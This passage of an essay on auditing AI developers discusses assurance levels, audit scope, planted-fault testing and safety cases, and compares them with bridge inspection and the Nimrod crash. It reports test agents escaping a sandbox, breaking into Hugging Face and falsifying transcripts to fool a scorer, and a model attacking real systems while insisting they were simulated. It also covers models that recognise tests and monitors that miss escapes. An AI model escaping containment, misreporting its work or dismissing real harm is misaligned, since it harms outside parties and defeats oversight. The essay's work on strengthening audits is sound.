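| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says about itself | Several versions of one system and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
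| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Partial access to models' inner workings, test logs, decision records and staff, for months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models, training data and safety-related messages, for years | Several million dollars a year |
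| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks | The above, plus hardware inspections, surprise visits and records that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might report after three weeks that it found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That would rule out some obvious dangers, but the auditor could not tell whether staff follow the procedures they describe. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of this kind.

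Second-level auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests and compare records of release decisions with what staff say in interviews. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They should catch sloppy work and selective reporting in the areas they sample, but could miss a training run that the developer hid from them.

At the third level, the auditor may examine any system or decision, and someone other than the developer pays for the audit. The fourth level assumes that the developer will exploit every opportunity to cheat. It resembles the verification of an arms control treaty, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

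In January 2026, they judged only the first level achievable immediately. They expected the second by mid-2026 if developers invested in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. The third and fourth were not yet feasible. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 with rapid investment, but called both dates uncertain. They recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

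The levels describe what auditors are allowed to see and do, and the accounts of what an audit at each level could detect are expert judgements. A team with excellent access may still be bad at finding faults, just as trained bridge inspectors differed widely in how many of the same cracks they found.

### Whole companies and conclusions that expire

An audit can assess one model correctly and still be wrong about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it. The auditor may examine the safest product while riskier versions run elsewhere. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of a system that acts on its own for hours. And a company may guard its public service well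 but leave the model easy to steal, so that a thief could run it without the safeguards.

They conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Records of computing use can reveal a model that nobody mentioned. Interviews can show that staff routinely take a shortcut that the written procedure forbids.

The OpenAI incident supports this argument. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research model that the company never intended to release, so an audit limited to released products would have left it out. But a whole company is much harder to judge than one model, and an auditor who has to cover all of it may not examine any part closely. Brundage and colleagues allow for audits of individual parts, as long as the auditor states what has to be true for the result to apply to the rest of the company.

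They also want audit conclusions to expire. Suppose an auditor finds that a filter blocks 98% of dangerous requests. The report would state which model, filter settings and tools the auditor tested, and the conclusion would lapse when any of them changed significantly. Automated checks would monitor settings that change daily, a new release or a serious accident would prompt a fresh review, and a periodic audit would cover matters that change more slowly, such as management. Federal bridge reviewers, by contrast, may keep last year's rating unless they learn of a reason to change it.

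Somebody still has to decide which changes are significant. If the developer decides, it has a motive to call most of them minor. Automatic triggers, such as any change to the list of tools a model can use, would give it less discretion.

### What a passed test leaves open

Even an up-to-date test covers only a few of the situations an AI model will meet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into real systems. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. At the same rate, a tester would need about 70,000 new runs for a 95% chance of seeing another break-in.

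Four of the six cases came from a single exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Repeating a different exercise 70,000 times might never have produced the problem, so the variety of tests matters as well as the number.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is probably too low for 2026 models. However, the study measured whether models could spot a test when asked, not whether they changed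 their behaviour.

More recently, Anthropic simulated the situation in which one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would act this way against a real company.

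During the original incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, although it was on the real internet. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. Anthropic later edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from points partway through. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

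A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual because someone is watching, as hospital staff seem to do during an inspection, or worse because it treats the harm as imaginary. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can recognise the test. In an invented case, a test exposes 90% of the dangerous models that do not recognise it and none of those that do, and safe models always pass. If no dangerous model recognises the test, a safe model is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one. If half of the dangerous models recognise it, the test exposes only 45% of them, and a safe model is only about 1.8 times as likely to pass (1 ÷ 0.55).

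A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Auditors can reduce this problem by checking records of real use. This catches misbehaviour only after it has begun, so it works best when a monitor can stop the model quickly.

### Measuring an audit with planted faults

An ordinary audit report does not show how many faults the auditor missed, but planting faults can provide an estimate. Someone the auditor does not report to creates harmless defects, such as a filter switched off on an isolated copy of a system or a false entry in a test record, and counts how many the auditor reports. The Purdue researchers tested bridge inspectors in much the same way, using steel specimens whose cracks they had already mapped.

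Suppose a developer plants 20 faults and the auditors find 12 of them, or 60%, along with nine real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those nine are about 60% of the real faults, so there are about 15 in total and the auditors have missed about six. The estimate is rough because only 20 faults were planted. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real faults between 11 and 25.

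The detection rate also determines how much a clean result should lower the estimated chance of a fault. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has one serious fault, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such faults 60% of the time, a clean result would lower that chance to about 9%. If it finds them 90% of the time, a clean result would lower it to about 2.4%.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a similar test with an AI model. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and four teams investigated it without knowing the aim. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not. One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result is consistent with the view that auditors need more than a customer's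 access.

The people who plant faults can only imitate dangers they have thought of, and those may be easier to find than the rest. A developer that chose the faults could make them easy to find and advertise a high score. An outside body should therefore choose them, vary them from year to year and keep their number secret. Each fault must also be safe to leave in place until someone finds it.

### The agents that reached outside systems

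OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The company switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In July 2026, agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape the sandbox and then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

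OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and gaining forbidden internet access, but the managers who handled a security incident in July did not know how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after a breakdown, the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. It closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

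Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. As with the rust at Davis-Besse, hindsight may make these warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, so staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Anthropic's agents did not have to break out of their test environments to reach the internet, because a configuration error had left the connection open. An outside partner had built the environments, and Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. According to a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a US House member, the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first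 search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

An auditor could have checked these environments in three ways before the incidents.

| Check | Anthropic's test environments | OpenAI's sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Prompts stating that there was no internet access, which was false | A validated sandbox, but also records of alerts that nobody had fully resolved |
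| Configuration | An open connection to the internet | No direct connection, but possible indirect ones |
| Live test | A simple attempt to connect would have succeeded | A simple attempt would have failed, but a skilled and persistent one might have succeeded |

Almost any check of the environment itself would have revealed the problem in the Anthropic case. The problem in the OpenAI case would have been harder to detect because the configuration was largely what the company had intended. An auditor in June might have accepted the indirect connections as a reasonable way for agents to install software. The most useful evidence may have been in the files, provided that the auditor read the alerts and asked why the test had continued.

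These checks would not have been enough to assess a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August. According to Anthropic, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. For that test, the auditor would have needed to know whether anyone could detect and stop an agent that went beyond its task.

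#### How independent was METR's review?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside review of the OpenAI incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them a broader set of 1,196. An auditor who had accepted the first selection would have seen much less of the incident.

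METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the review covered and could remove confidential information from the published version. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes, so it cannot show whether the company acted effectively on what it found. The researchers acknowledge considering whether a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

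The agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

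According to The Decoder, METR says investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR's agreement to review Anthropic's incidents goes further than its agreement with OpenAI in some respects. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

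### Testing one claim: "test agents cannot reach the internet"

A developer might make this claim in its safety policy, and an auditor could collect two very different files of evidence about it.

| Part of the claim | Compliance evidence | Safety evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The environment has no connection | A specification that says so, signed by the company that built it | An attempt to reach an outside address from inside, before every run |
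| No indirect route exists | An approved list of the services agents may use | A map of everything those services can reach, and a supervised attempt to get out by experts and by the model itself |
| Someone would notice an escape | A monitoring policy | A staged, harmless escape that staff do not expect, with the time until an alert |
| Someone would stop it | A list of who is on call | A timed drill, and past alerts with the name of whoever let the run continue |
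| The claim is still true | The date of the last audit | A new test after each change to the environment |

Every item in the middle column could have been in order at both companies. The items in the right column would probably have exposed Anthropic's open connection on the first attempt. They would have given OpenAI a better chance, though no certainty, of finding the flaw that the agents found. The third row would also have mattered at OpenAI, which had systems that monitor models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate comes from a test on a known case, and a staged escape that nobody expected would be stronger evidence.

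Anthropic's rules for outside testers now include several of these steps. Testers should verify the isolation before every test, ask the model to try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. The last rule addresses a cause that no network check would reveal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind its incident, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

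The failure rates of layers of protection can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. If agents escape in one run in 1,000 and a monitor independently misses one escape in ten, an escape goes unnoticed in one run in 10,000. But the same cause can defeat both layers. When Anthropic tried some of its new monitors on the old transcripts, Mythos 5's reasoning that its targets were simulated also misled a monitor, which raised no alarm. An auditor should therefore test the layers together as well as one at a time.

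An auditor could never prove that escape from an environment is impossible. The auditor could more honestly report, for example, that a named team made 40 attempts to get out of a particular environment in a particular week, that none succeeded, and that staff noticed 36 of them within ten minutes. The report would also need to state that the result applies only until the environment changes. Even 40 failures out of 40 would be consistent with a success rate of about 7% for attempts of the same kind.

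### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A developer could instead be responsible for a whole safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a main claim, such as that testing a model will not harm outsiders, into smaller ones: the sandbox holds, staff would notice an escape, and they could stop it in time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. A checklist can leave out whether anyone could stop an escape, but a good safety case would show that gap.

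A safety case can miss a fatal hazard. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had recently produced a safety case for the fleet. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for some 30 years, and the work became a paper exercise. BAE Systems left many hazards open or unclassified, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, did not do its job properly.

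Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to focus attention on what could go wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more basic criticism in 2011. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them, so she thought engineers should try to show that it is unsafe.

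Defenders of safety cases can reply that a second team should look for flaws in the argument, and the assurance levels include a version of this. At the second level, auditors verify most or all of a developer's safety case, and at the third they directly check everything important in it. This answers Leveson's objection only if the auditors look for counterevidence themselves, because a reviewer who merely confirms that each claim has a document attached is doing a compliance audit of the safety case.

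OpenAI's validated sandbox would have looked like good evidence in a safety case written in June 2026. A hostile reviewer might have asked who had tried to escape it, how skilled they were compared with the new model, and what had happened after the alert of 27 June. A safety case lets a reviewer ask those questions, but somebody still has to run the tests.

### Cost, secrecy, expertise and comparable results

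Deep audits are expensive. The computing credits METR used in its short review cost about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire first-level audit might. A small developer could struggle to pay for a second-level audit, and helping auditors takes safety staff away from work on safeguards, much as South Dakota feared that bridge inspections would take money from repairs. But quick checks can be among the most useful. Trying to reach an outside address before a test, for example, takes minutes. It makes sense to require such checks everywhere and keep the expensive audit levels for the most capable models.

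Confidentiality is a more serious difficulty, because a full account of a developer's weaknesses would help attackers as well as rivals. METR included more than 100 excerpts of models' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR stated at the start of the public report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to wonder whether OpenAI removed the worst finding without disclosure. Brundage and colleagues also propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

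Few people can do this work, and METR was the outside reviewer for both companies' incidents. If it misses a type of fault at one developer, it may well miss the same type at the next. Joint teams and formal accreditation could increase the number of auditors, though rushing to certify them could bring in many people who only check paperwork. AI tools let three people search more than a thousand long transcripts. An auditor could also test those tools by inserting known incidents into a set of transcripts and counting how many the AI reports.

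Deeper audits also rely more on judgement, so their results are harder to compare. Two auditors would agree on whether a test took place but may reasonably disagree about whether a sandbox is strong enough. Keeping a common core of plain compliance checks alongside the deeper work would help. Regulators could also measure the disagreement, as the FHWA did when it sent 49 inspectors to the same bridges. If two teams separately audited the same developer with the same planted faults, their detection rates could be compared even if their methods and opinions differed.
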